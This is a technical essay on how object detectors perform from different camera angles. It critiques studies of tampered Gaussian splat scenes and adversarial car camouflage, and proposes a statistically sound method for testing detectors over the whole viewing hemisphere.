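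These numbers can also store changes unrelated to reflections. In one tampered scene, a blob on a car was green from the side and grey from above.

### The CLOAK experiment

*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, by Matthew Hull and others at Georgia Tech and the Technology Innovation Institute, describes an experiment called CLOAK. The researchers rendered a car from 210 positions over a hemisphere. The car looked normal from 110 of them. From 80 overhead positions, its surface looked like a road, and from 20 positions directly behind the car, its surface showed a stop sign.

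YOLOv8, a detector from 2023, found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views (73%) and in 2 of the 80 altered overhead views (2.5%). The paper gives no count for the 20 rear views.

The difference between the 73% and 2.5% detection rates does not measure the effect of tampering, because the two rates come from different camera positions. YOLOv8 missed the car in 30 of the 110 normal views (27%), and an unaltered car can be much harder to detect from overhead than from lower down. The paper does not report how often YOLOv8 found the unaltered car from the same 80 overhead positions. If it would have found the car in 73% of them, or 58 views, tampering caused a net loss of 56 detections. If it would have found the car in only two, tampering made no difference to the total.

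The researchers also saw the detector's confidence fall as the camera moved from ground level towards the altered views. That does not prove that the alterations were the cause either, since confidence may also fall as a camera rises above an unaltered car.

The missing control is the same scene with an unaltered car, rendered from the same 80 positions with the same lighting and distances, and run through YOLOv8 at the same threshold. The unaltered car should also be a splat scene, because the blobs themselves may blur details the detector needs. Comparing the results at each position would show how many views caused YOLOv8 to miss the car only after the tampering. A third version with an arbitrary pattern on the car would show whether the road texture matters or whether any strange pattern would have the same effect.

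### The control in the follow-up study

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same team, supplied most of this control. It compared unaltered and altered cars from the same overhead positions, using six detectors. On average, the detectors found the unaltered cars in 52.8% of the views. The rate fell to 28.7% when the cars looked like road and 24.8% when they looked like grass. Tampering therefore has a real effect, but the detectors missed even the unaltered cars in almost half of the views.

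The table shows the share of overhead views in which each detector correctly boxed one of the three cars.

| Detector | Unaltered | Road texture | Grass texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 79.7% | 73.8% | 48.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 74.4% | 54.7% | 26.6% |
| YOLOv11 | 56.8% | 10.6% | 27.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| DETR | 34.8% | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 31.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

YOLOv8, the only detector in the CLOAK experiment, did worst in the other study at finding the unaltered car, with a detection rate of 31.6%. If that rate also applied to CLOAK's 80 overhead views, YOLOv8 would have found the unaltered car in about 25 of them. Tampering would then explain about 23 of the 78 misses, and the overhead angle would explain the other 55. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different camera positions.

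Detectors that were already weak from overhead generally lost the most detections. When the car looked like road, YOLOv3 kept more than nine-tenths of its detections, while YOLOv8 kept almost none. DETR was an exception because it was weak on the unaltered car but did fairly well with the road texture.

Hull and colleagues also tampered with a splat scene made from photographs of a real blue car. The six detectors' average AP50 fell from 55 to 35, a smaller drop than for the computer-made cars. The detectors found an unaltered stop sign in 82.5% of views from ground level, but in only 26.3% when it was altered to look like a clock.

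### Digital scenes and physical cars

So far, the risk has been shown only for digital scenes. People can download splat scenes from public websites, often without the original photographs, and developers use such scenes to train and test vision systems for cars and robots. A tampered scene used in training could teach a detector to ignore cars seen from above. In testing, it could make a detector appear to have a blind spot that it does not have with the real object.

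Neither study shows a physical car that changes its appearance in this way. Hull and colleagues limit their claims to digital scenes and leave printed objects to future work. Ordinary paint cannot look like a car from one side and like grass from another.

Hiding a car from an overhead camera may not require such paint, however. When the researchers removed all direction-dependent colour from the blobs, most of the detectors did about as badly on the altered overhead views as before. YOLOv5's AP50 rose only from 27 to 29, and YOLOv8's from 2 to 3. Direction-dependent colour mainly hides the change when the car is viewed from other angles. A car's roof is already hard to see from the street, so a physical pattern on the roof could have a similar effect on an overhead camera.

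### Checks for tampered scenes

Hull and colleagues tried two published defences, which they rebuilt because neither had public code. The first filters fine detail out of the rendered pictures and builds a new scene from them. The second modifies a clean scene in advance to make later editing harder. Averaged over several objects, the first defence restored only 6.1% of the lost detections and the second only 2.5%.

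With the second defence, detection of the cars fell to 0.1% for the grass texture and 3.6% for the road texture, far below the rates without a defence. The comparison doesn't include an untampered scene with the defence applied, so the defence itself may have made the cars harder to detect.

Another approach is to check whether the views of a scene agree with one another. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such checks on 37 clean scenes and 414 tampered versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the checks scored from 0.43 to 0.59. To catch 95% of the tampered scenes, even the best of them would have wrongly flagged 84% of the clean ones.

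These checks scored at most 0.58 on *StealthAttack* (2025), one of the attacks they should have had a good chance of catching. It makes a false object visible from one chosen position and disturbs the other views only slightly. Checks that looked for odd patches in the original pictures, or for unstable behaviour while the scene was being built, did better, scoring 0.77 and 0.78. But someone who downloads a finished scene usually has neither the pictures nor a record of how the scene was built.

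Changes made only to the blobs' colour numbers were the hardest to find. The best check of the finished blobs scored 0.49 on GuardSplat, a method that hides a message in those numbers. The benchmark does not include CLOAK, and this result may not apply to it, because CLOAK repaints a whole car while GuardSplat is meant to leave the picture looking the same.

*GS-Checker* (2025) instead compares the properties of different blobs to locate tampered areas, and reports accurate results. Any such check also has to allow for real reflections, which make views of an untampered object differ too. A person might be able to spot a change as obvious as CLOAK's by looking at the object from every side, including from above.

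### Patterned cars, angle by angle

Patterns that hide physical objects from detectors are an older idea, and researchers increasingly report how well they work at each angle. Liang and colleagues reported results by angle for several car patterns and for the unaltered car. The table shows YOLOv3's AP50, so a lower score means the car was better hidden.

| Surface of the car | 0° elevation | 20° | 45° | 60° |
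|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 99.8 | 85.4 | 45.3 |
| DAS pattern (2021) | 93.4 | 98.3 | 73.5 | 45.3 |
| FCA pattern (2022) | 93.4 | 70.2 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| RAUCA pattern (2024) | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Liang and colleagues' pattern (2025) | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DAS pattern had no measurable effect at 60°, where the unaltered car scored exactly the same. Without the unaltered car in the first row as a control, the pattern would seem to work well at that angle, because the score is less than half of what it is at 0°. Compared with the unaltered car, the FCA pattern lowered the score by 4 points at 0°, 75 at 45° and 42 at 60°. Its effect was largest at 45°, although the score itself was lowest at 60°.

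All four patterns left the car most visible from low down. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which have no pattern and are easy to see from the side. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, mapped the attacks' success in cells of 10° by 10° and found something similar. The patterns they compared worked well from the front, the rear and above, but most of the earlier ones did much worse when a level camera faced the side of the car.

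Tests of patterned clothing show the same trend with camera height. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, rendered people walking in patterned clothes and measured the share of video frames in which YOLOv3 failed to detect them. When the camera rose from 40° to 70°, this share increased from 7% to 53% for the weakest of four earlier patterns and from 67% to 92% for the strongest. But the results include no one in ordinary clothes. People seen from steeply above may be harder to detect whatever they wear, so the patterns may account for only part of the increase.

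A single overall control score also cannot show whether a weak result at one angle comes from the pattern or from the angle. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tests a car pattern at different azimuths and distances but gives only one average score for the normally painted car (61.8 out of 100).

Tests on physical objects usually cover fewer angles and use small models. Liang and colleagues stuck their pattern on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from three elevations, and *R-PGA* (2026) also used a 1:24 toy car. The pattern by Liu, Wang and colleagues succeeded about 10 percentage points less often on a 1:18 model than in simulation. Zhou and colleagues filmed people in real printed clothes, but could only keep the camera's elevation within 10° of 65°.

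### When a miss counts as a success

Many of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of pictures in which the detector misses the altered object. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, point out that this measure assumes the detector would have found the unaltered object. They simulated 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even with no pattern on it. The patterns succeeded in 40 of the other 86, or 47%. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%.

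Patterns succeeded in 78% of the combinations with a fixed, raised camera, but in only 20% of those where the camera flew over the object, so a pattern tested from one fixed position may seem far more effective than it would be against a moving camera. These rates are approximate because there were fewer than 20 usable combinations per camera path on average.

Phute and colleagues also tested a car with a random pattern, which shows how much any strange paint affects a detector. DETR found the unaltered car from a fixed, raised camera in all nine weather and lighting conditions. With the random pattern, DETR's AP50 stayed at 100 at noon but fell to 10 at dusk and 0 at night. When the camera flew over the car at noon, the random pattern lowered AP50 from 89 to 64, while the pattern the researchers designed to defeat DETR lowered it only to 78.

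## How to test a detector over the whole viewing hemisphere

Most of what a tester needs to check a detector from every direction above the ground already exists. Simulators can render the pictures, geometry determines where to put the cameras and how to average the results, and a 2026 benchmark for search-and-rescue drones has a sound rule for setting the detection threshold. To test a car detector, one would:

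1. collect 3D models of about 60 different cars
2. place them in several 3D scenes, under several kinds of light
3. fix the detection threshold using ordinary photographs, before rendering any test pictures
4. point the camera at each car from about 125 evenly spaced directions, always from the same distance
5. record the detector's confidence in each picture, with a zero if it misses the car
6. draw a viewpoint map and calculate the scores
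7. photograph real cars from positions where the detector did badly and from some where it did well

### Cars, scenes and distance

The tester should choose the cars without checking whether the detector recognises them, because dropping the hard ones would inflate its score. An easy picture of each car still helps to find faulty 3D models. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a bowl in an easy pose on a white background, and their classifier recognised it 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. If the classifier also missed that bowl from an unusual angle, the angle might not be the reason.

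The test needs more than one scene because accuracy can depend on the background. When Leclerc and colleagues put 16 objects in front of 20 backgrounds, the classifier's average accuracy was five times lower at a grey pier than in a factory yard. Each scene should be a complete 3D model, so that images from a high camera show the ground around the car and images from a low one show the street behind it. The ground should vary between scenes (tarmac, gravel, grass). Otherwise, a problem with tarmac could look like a blind spot overhead on the map. The sun's direction relative to the car should vary too. If the sun were always behind the car, every front view would show its shaded side.

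The first round keeps the camera at one distance from the car's centre. A second round from further away shows whether a blind spot grows as the car gets smaller in the picture.

### How many camera directions

Imagine a round blind spot that covers every direction within an angle *a* of its centre. Its share of the viewing hemisphere is

1 − cos *a*,

which is 1.5% for a radius of 10° and 0.38% for a radius of 5°. One randomly chosen view therefore misses it with probability cos *a*, and *n* views all miss it with probability (cos *a*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, so

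*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(cos *a*).

That gives 196 random views for a radius of 10° and 786 for a radius of 5°. Halving the radius quadruples the number of views. If the 210 views in the CLOAK experiment had been random, they would have had a 96% chance of hitting a given 10° blind spot but only a 55% chance of hitting a 5° one.

The formula assumes that the whole blind spot is above the horizon. If a blind spot is centred on the horizon, such as one around the street-level view of a car's side, half of it is outside the hemisphere. Hitting the remaining half of a 10° blind spot with the same probability takes 393 random views.

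A tester who chooses camera directions at random should draw sin *e* evenly between 0 and 1, where *e* is the elevation, because the hemisphere's area between two elevations is proportional to the difference between their sines. Drawing *e* itself evenly would put a third of the cameras above 60°, where only 13.4% of the hemisphere lies.

Random views also bunch together and leave gaps. With 196 random views, at least 5% of the hemisphere is typically still more than 10° from any camera. About 80 evenly spaced cameras, in an ideal honeycomb pattern, would put every direction within 10° of one, and about 320 would put every direction within 5°.

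A simple approximation is the Fibonacci lattice, which *An Image Detectability Field as a Viewpoint Utility for 2D-3D Localization* (2026) uses to spread twelve reference views over a sphere. For *N* cameras on a hemisphere, numbered *i* = 0 to *N* − 1, one version is

sin *e* = (*i* + 0.5)/*N* and azimuth = *i* × 137.5°.

The first part gives each camera an equal share of the area, and the second keeps neighbouring cameras from lining up. This pattern needs roughly 125 cameras for 10° and 490 for 5°, plus a few just below the horizon to close gaps at the edge.

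A tester can check any layout for gaps. The angle δ between two directions follows from

cos δ = sin *e*₁ sin *e*₂ + cos *e*₁ cos *e*₂ cos(*a*₁ − *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their azimuths. A program can generate many thousands of directions and find the one furthest from its nearest camera. That distance is the radius of the largest round blind spot that could go unnoticed. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026), a study of 3D reconstruction, uses a simpler measure, 360° minus the largest gap in azimuth between neighbouring cameras. Eight cameras 45° apart score 315°, but they would score the same if all of them were at street level, because the measure ignores elevation.

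With 125 cameras, only about two fall within a 10° blind spot. The tester should therefore add cameras wherever the first round gives low scores, to find how far the blind spot extends. An automated search, like the one by Ma and colleagues, can then look for narrower failures between the cameras.

### One threshold, fixed beforehand

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on aerial pictures with simulated smoke, flood water, darkness and other conditions. They set each detector's threshold once per dataset, picking the value with the best F1 score on clean validation pictures, and kept it for all 28 conditions. A drone crew cannot search for a better threshold during a mission, so re-tuning it for each condition would give better results than the crew would get. Re-tuning could also make a detector seem robust when only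 its threshold had changed.

A detector's threshold should also stay the same across camera angles, because lowering it for overhead views could hide a weakness the map is meant to reveal. The threshold should still differ between detectors. In AegisBench, the best values ranged from 0.30 for YOLOv11 on one dataset to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN on the other.

A fixed confidence threshold can make a failure look worse than it is if many correct boxes score just below it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore reported AP50, which needs no confidence threshold, alongside the share of people found. In simulated dusk, with about a twentieth of the original light, none of the detectors found anyone, and AP50 was at most 1 out of 100. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the detectors produced almost no correct boxes. A viewpoint test can report both measures for each part of the hemisphere.

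False alarms also matter, because a detector that drew "car" boxes everywhere could have a perfect map if the test measured only missed cars. Simulated glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false detections on one dataset from 33 to 655. A viewpoint test can measure false alarms by rendering the same scenes from the same cameras without the car.

There is a case for varying the threshold in a working system, though. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, wanted a detector to miss no more than 20% of objects in any weather. With one threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. They then set a separate threshold for each condition, using the highest value that satisfies

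[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.20,

where *n* is the number of calibration pictures and *R* is the average share of objects missed in them. The second term is a safety margin for small samples. With 50 pictures, *R* must be at most 18.4%.

This method brought the miss rate below 20% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. At night on a different driving dataset, it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. The method also requires the current condition to be identified, and the team's attempts to identify fog from the camera image failed. Meeting this requirement is easier for a fixed street camera, because its operator can work out the angle at which it views each patch of ground.

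The two approaches are compatible. If a system will use different thresholds at different angles, the test should use them too, provided the tester sets them beforehand using images outside the test set.

### Recording misses and drawing the map

For each picture, the renderer supplies the car's true box. The tester records the highest confidence among the detector's "car" boxes that overlap the true box by at least half, or zero if there are none. Unlike the averages of Shams and colleagues, this record includes every miss. CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), a draft European standard, requires software to guard against misleading results from calculations over an empty set, and averaging confidence when there are no boxes is one such calculation.

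Two maps are useful, one of the detection rate at the fixed threshold and one of the average confidence with misses counted as zero. A rectangular plot of azimuth against elevation exaggerates overhead views. A disc with the overhead view at its centre avoids this if each view's distance from the centre is

*r* = √2 × sin((90° − *e*)/2).

On the disc, the horizon is a circle of radius 1, an elevation of 30° is a circle of radius 0.71, and an elevation of 60° is a circle of radius 0.37. Equal areas on the disc represent equal areas of the hemisphere. The colours should change continuously. Shams and colleagues coloured every average below 0.6 red in their tables, so 0.55 and 0.0 look alike.

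### Comparing the confidence of two detectors

A map of average confidence can show where one detector is weak, but comparing maps from different detectors can mislead. One detector may give most of its correct boxes a score of 0.9 and another 0.5, even if both find the same cars. With open-vocabulary detectors, the score also depends on how the user words the prompt. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), the same object could score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another, so the tester has to keep both the prompt and the threshold constant.

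In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues show how much a shared threshold can distort a comparison. They measured calibration error, the gap between the average confidence of a group of boxes and the share that are correct. The detector with the highest error at the common threshold of 0.30 had the lowest at 0.70.

They recommend converting the scores after training. One method is isotonic regression, which uses labelled pictures to fit a curve that maps the detector's raw score to the quality of its boxes and never falls as the score rises. If only 60% of a detector's boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct, the curve can turn 0.9 into 0.6. This requires few resources and no retraining. For the D-DETR detector, it cut the calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points and left AP unchanged at 44.1.

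That result came from fitting the curve on pictures from the same dataset as the test. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it on another dataset, the error rose to 14.2, worse than with no correction. A curve fitted on street-level photographs could therefore be wrong for overhead views, so the tester should check it separately in each part of the hemisphere. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* points out the problem that detectors return many boxes with scores near zero, so the check should use only boxes above the threshold.

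*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* notes that better-calibrated scores do not guarantee a particular miss rate. It is safer to compare detectors by their detection rates, with each detector at its own fixed threshold.

### Three averages of the same results

Reweighting the angles can change the overall score more than switching to a better detector would. The table uses invented detection rates for a detector that works well from low elevations and poorly from overhead.

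| Elevation | Detection rate | Share of the hemisphere | Share of an equal-step grid | Share of one street system's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 95% | 50% | 33.3% | 95% |
| 30° to 60° | 80% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 5% |
| 60° to 90° | 30% | 13.4% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Overall score | | 81% | 68% | 94% |

The 81% is the chance that the detector finds a car from a direction chosen uniformly at random from the hemisphere. It is useful for comparing detectors when nobody knows where the cameras will be.

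The 94% is the share of cars this street system would find. An operator needs this figure to decide whether to install the system, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles overhead views, because they have no weight in it.

The 68% comes from a grid with equal steps in azimuth and elevation, a common choice because such grids are easy to make. The figure depends on that choice, and doesn't represent a random viewing direction or any particular use. Grolleau and colleagues used 16 azimuths at every elevation, so neighbouring views are about 22° apart for a level camera but only 2° apart at an elevation of 85°.

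An equal-step grid is still useful for separating the effects of the two angles. Grolleau and colleagues used one to compare elevations across all azimuths, then azimuths across all elevations. To get an overall score from such a grid, the tester can average the results, weighting each by the cosine of its elevation, a correction the Fibonacci lattice doesn't need.

### Scores for the worst views

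Even an average weighted by area can hide a small blind spot. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars from everywhere except a circle of 10° radius, where it finds none. Its average is 93.6%. Two further scores make the problem visible:

- The worst-region score is the lowest detection rate in any circle of a chosen size. With a radius of 10°, it is 0% here.
- The lowest-decile score is the average over the worst tenth of the hemisphere. Here it is 81%, because the blind spot fills only about 15% of that tenth.

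The lowest-decile score is less affected by chance and better at showing widespread weakness. For the detector in the table, both scores would be 30%, because the overhead band scores 30% throughout and covers more than a tenth of the hemisphere.

The worst-region score tends to be too low because a region can score worst partly by chance. If a detector's true detection rate were 90% from every direction, and the tester tried 60 cars from each of 125 directions, the lowest-scoring direction would typically score about 80%, even if every miss were independent. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the cars to find the worst region and the other half to measure the detection rate there.

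### Why the number of cars matters most

Sixty cars and 125 directions make 7,500 pictures. If they were independent, an average of 81% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. But neighbouring views of the same car look almost the same, and a car that is hard to detect from one angle is often hard from the next. The margin depends mainly on how much the results differ between cars. If each car's own average typically differs from the overall one by 15 points (one standard deviation), the margin is

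2 × 15/√60 ≈ 3.9 points.

More cameras would make the map finer but would hardly reduce this margin. Halving it would take 240 cars.

For a less regular score, such as the lowest decile, the tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws 60 cars at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and calculates the score from all the pictures of the cars it drew. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. Vinaykumar and Kamasani resampled single images instead, which in a viewpoint test would treat 125 pictures of one car as 125 independent pieces of evidence.

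A perfect result in one direction also leaves some uncertainty. If a detector finds all 60 test cars seen from directly behind, its true miss rate from that direction could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. With only 20 cars, it could be as high as 14%.

Results also vary between training runs of the same design. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times, changing only the random starting point, and the three versions found 18%, 20% and 23% of people in mildly darkened pictures. A test of one trained copy therefore applies only to that copy. Anyone comparing how well two designs handle viewpoint should test several trained copies of each.

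### Confirming suspect regions with photographs

A blind spot on the map may come from the renderer rather than the detector. In 3DB's studio test, renders matched photographs less reliably for metal objects, which matters for cars because they are largely metal and glass.

The tester should photograph several real cars from each suspect region, at the same distance and in similar light, using a drone or a lift for the high positions. A short video that sweeps through the region, like those in the ViewFool study, is better than one picture. The tester should also photograph cars from some regions where the detector did well on the renders. Photos from the suspect regions alone could reveal false blind spots, but not real ones that the renders missed.

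If the detector reliably finds the real cars, the region comes off the list, and the 3D models or the lighting need checking. Reflections on the roof and windscreen are a likely place to start.

### What standards and regulations ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary by UNECE, the UN body responsible, the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on monitoring vehicles in service and on a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. The companion regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026).

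Neither summary mentions a range of camera angles that manufacturers must cover. A manufacturer could include viewpoint maps in its safety case, but its simulator would then have to meet strict credibility requirements, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Those requirements are another reason to check renders against photographs. In March 2026, regulators were still developing a guidance document, which could add detail.

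Tests of automatic braking specify how people move, which indirectly limits the test to a few viewpoints. In ISO's *Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2023), the pedestrian either walks along the road or approaches it at right angles. The car's camera therefore captures mainly front, back or side views from a low elevation. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, defines its cases by type of collision, such as a car hitting an adult or child in its path. These tests measure whether the whole car reacts in time, so a pass does not show how its detector performs at other angles.

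The CEN-CENELEC draft covers computer vision in general. Its overview recommends test data that are statistically representative of real operating conditions, which corresponds to the 94% in the table rather than the 81%. It also warns that accuracy scores alone do not guarantee stable performance in every setting.

For drones, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest that agencies buying a detection system require separate results for each condition. Their list covers night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain, but not the camera's height or tilt. Adding detection rates by elevation would be a small change.

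### Full coverage or only the angles in use

The main objection to testing the whole hemisphere, suggested by the draft standard's emphasis on operating conditions, is that many of its views never occur in practice. A detector for street-level cameras loses nothing if it fails from directly overhead, and trying to fix that failure could make it worse at street level. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on darkened pictures, one of them, RT-DETR, found more people in the dark but 3 percentage points fewer in clear daylight.

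But uses change, and a full map can be reweighted. If the city moved its cameras to lamp posts, 20% of its pictures might come from the lowest band, 60% from the middle and 20% from the highest. The detection rates in the table then give

0.2 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 73%.

A test limited to the original cameras could not have predicted this, because it would have contained no pictures from above 60°.

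Operators also cannot count on discovering a blind spot later. AegisBench's detectors mostly failed by returning no box rather than a misplaced one, and a missing box leaves no visible error.

With two distances and a random choice of scene and light for each picture, the test needs 15,000 renders. At 15 seconds each, the time 3DB took for a complex room, that is about two and a half days on one machine. Rendering every combination of three scenes and two kinds of light would take 16 days. Good 3D models of 60 cars may well cost more than the computing. Taking 15,000 real photographs from measured positions would be far more work than rendering them.

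How much of the hemisphere to test therefore depends on who is testing. A company that sells one detector for many kinds of camera has good reason to map the whole hemisphere, since it cannot know where its customers will put their cameras. The operator of a single fixed camera would learn more from a few hundred labelled pictures taken by that camera, with as many different cars as possible, and needs a wider map only before moving the camera.
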